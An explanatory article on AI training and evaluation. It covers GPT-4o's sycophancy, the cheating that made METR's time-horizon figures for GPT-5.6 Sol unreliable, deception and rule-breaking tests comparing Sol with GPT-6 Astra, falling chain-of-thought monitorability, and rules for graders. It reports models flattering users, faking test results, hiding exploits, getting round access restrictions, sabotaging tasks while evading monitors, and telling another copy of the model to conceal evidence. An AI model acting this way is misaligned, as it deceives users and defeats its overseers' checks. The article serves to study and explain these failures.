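OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail the same week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, which cover whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

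The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers can show how a useful signal might do this.

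| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Reward with 20% weight on ratings | Reward with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Fails to do the task | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The ratings correctly put the failed reply last, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the flattering reply overtakes the candid one once ratings have more than about 43% of the weight. Suppose their weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 points. Either change alone would leave the candid reply ahead, but both together would put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each of the changes it made had looked beneficial on its own.

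This explanation fits the facts, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and does not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn. The two accounts also differ slightly, so it is unclear how much more the thumbs ratings counted than before. The first describes the ratings as a regular part of training, while the second says that the update introduced an additional signal based on them.

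### The checks that passed

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the measures in such a test include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would be expected to pass.

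None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite their concerns because the metrics were positive and the test users liked it. It later said this was the wrong call.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

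OpenAI then promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, a version of the delayed rating. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over problems like deception or personality even when the A/B results were good. The promise to block launches may matter more, because it allows developers to overrule good ratings based on other evidence. Sycophancy tests can only catch a fault that developers already know about, and in the experiments with simulated users they sometimes missed it.

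OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### One set of runs, three measurements

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with scores they don't trust. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, faced this choice in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

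METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software.

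| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly affect a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, cheats in eight and succeeds in six of the other 12. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so cheating on the longest tasks can change it substantially. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher time-horizon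 estimates therefore extrapolate well beyond the length of the tasks.

Counting cheating as success is like accepting the observed reward in training, counting it as failure is like using a pessimistic estimate of the reward, and discarding it is like giving the suspect score no weight. Discarding it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

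Discarding attempts that involved cheating can also bias the estimate. The models that Wu and Tang trained turned to cheating when honest solutions were rare. If Sol does the same, most of the discarded attempts would have failed without cheating, and the remaining ones make Sol look too capable. METR's usual rule understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so the true figure could be below even 11.3 hours.

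METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The choice of rule did not affect Sol's behaviour because this was an evaluation of a finished model. During training, the rule would have affected its behaviour, and discarding would still have let undetected cheating earn the full reward, as in some of Wong and colleagues' runs.

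Evaluators can correct a score when they know the direction and rough size of its error. HealthBench, a set of medical questions that OpenAI uses to test its models, can give long answers higher scores simply because they have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers.

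| Model | Average length | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 characters | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 characters | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The correction reverses the order of the two models. By the same arithmetic, any rate above about 1.4 points per 500 characters would reverse it. A formula like this would not have helped METR, because cheating is weak evidence about whether the model could have completed the task honestly.

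### Fewer visible faults in Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and compared it with Sol on many tests of deception and rule-breaking. In the coding tests, deception means a misleading final message, such as a false claim that checks were run. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's deception rate was about four times Astra's. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to report this about ten times as often as Astra.

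The table gives some of the other results. The "planted shortcut" was a second copy of the answer that OpenAI hid in a part of the testing system the model was not supposed to attack. The label test comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
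| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

OpenAI designed many of these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The simulated coding tasks are closer to ordinary use. For these, OpenAI took real requests from its employees, gave both models the same conversation up to a certain point and had each write the next turn. Flags for minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, with decreases in deception and reward hacking, but flags for searching for credentials became more common.

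Using the same tasks for both models makes the comparison fair but can't show why Astra did better. OpenAI says it changed everything from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can tell from these results how much the grading contributed.

An earlier experiment came closer to isolating a cause. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

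The same doubt applies to Astra. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure for Astra reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. For this reason, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. When OpenAI removed the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This reduces the doubt, but it can't rule out cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

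Results also varied with the test. Astra never attacked OpenAI's planted shortcut, but in a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, it attacked open-source software outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by contributing malicious code. The institute had given it difficult hacking tasks and made it seem that internet access had been left on by accident. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside software in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

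### Misbehaviour that monitors miss

METR had written in June that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. It considered Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and would probably detect worse behaviour too. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

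Much of the monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In an earlier training run, OpenAI found that an agent had discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all its training environments. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

This source of evidence has become weaker. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving anyone. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could deliberately perform badly without being noticed when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during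 sabotage tasks.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the system card reports lower monitorability on its standard tests too, and in one evaluation Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning after simply learning that a monitor was present. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

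The drop in serious flags from 73 to 34 is hard to interpret because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in those tasks from the chain of thought. If the monitor caught, hypothetically, 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 85. Such a large fall in the detection rate seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting someone's data, because OpenAI's tests indicate that monitors can detect many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. Monitors could miss many more cases of subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor research.

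The system card also discusses "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines the result of an evaluation. Metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets, as it had with Sol. Models that reason about their graders aren't necessarily gaming them, and they may continue this reasoning after they stop writing it down.

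### What graders are allowed to see

If a grader reads a model's reasoning and penalises a stated plan to cheat, the model can improve its score by cheating without stating the plan. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that address this. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend preventing automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. They also recommend that developers avoid rewarding hacks, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and review training data partly by hand.

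These are recommendations, so they don't establish what OpenAI did in earlier training, though there is some evidence about that. In June, METR listed not training against the chain of thought among OpenAI's good practices, and the Astra system card says the company is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

Yet Astra's ability to control its own reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that this increase correlated with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but is still investigating the cause. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one incentive to disguise it, but this case suggests the reasoning can become less trustworthy anyway.

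The guidelines are also hard to combine. A grader that sees only the final work will sometimes reward a hack that the reasoning would have revealed. If developers used a monitor that reads the reasoning to find these cases, and then changed their rewards in response, the monitor would be acting as a grader. For a similar reason, Uesato and colleagues suggested keeping a tampering detector out of training.

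Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for several accidents in which it trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT). It adds that Anthropic does not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its claims about risk, and that the accidents are not representative of the company's safety work in general. Anthropic's 2025 study of production training linked reward hacks to broader misalignment, which gives the company its own reason to avoid rewarding them.

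The measures in OpenAI's guidelines loosely resemble the formal designs. Removing rewarded hacks is a form of discounting, and restricting what graders see removes one way a model can influence its score. But none of the measures is decoupled approval, delegation to a trusted advisor or a worst-case estimate of unseen rewards, and none has a mathematical guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not recommend MONA for current models. Developers publish only part of how they train their models, so one of them could be using such a design without having reported it.

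### Safety cases and outside assessors

The same guidelines propose that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the ideal version a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI described this as an aspiration. By 18 November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that it tests monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

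Outsiders have had little opportunity to check such statements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements to give staff from METR, Apollo and two other organisations access to some of its internal resources. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

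Apollo plans to publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects what readers can judge. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
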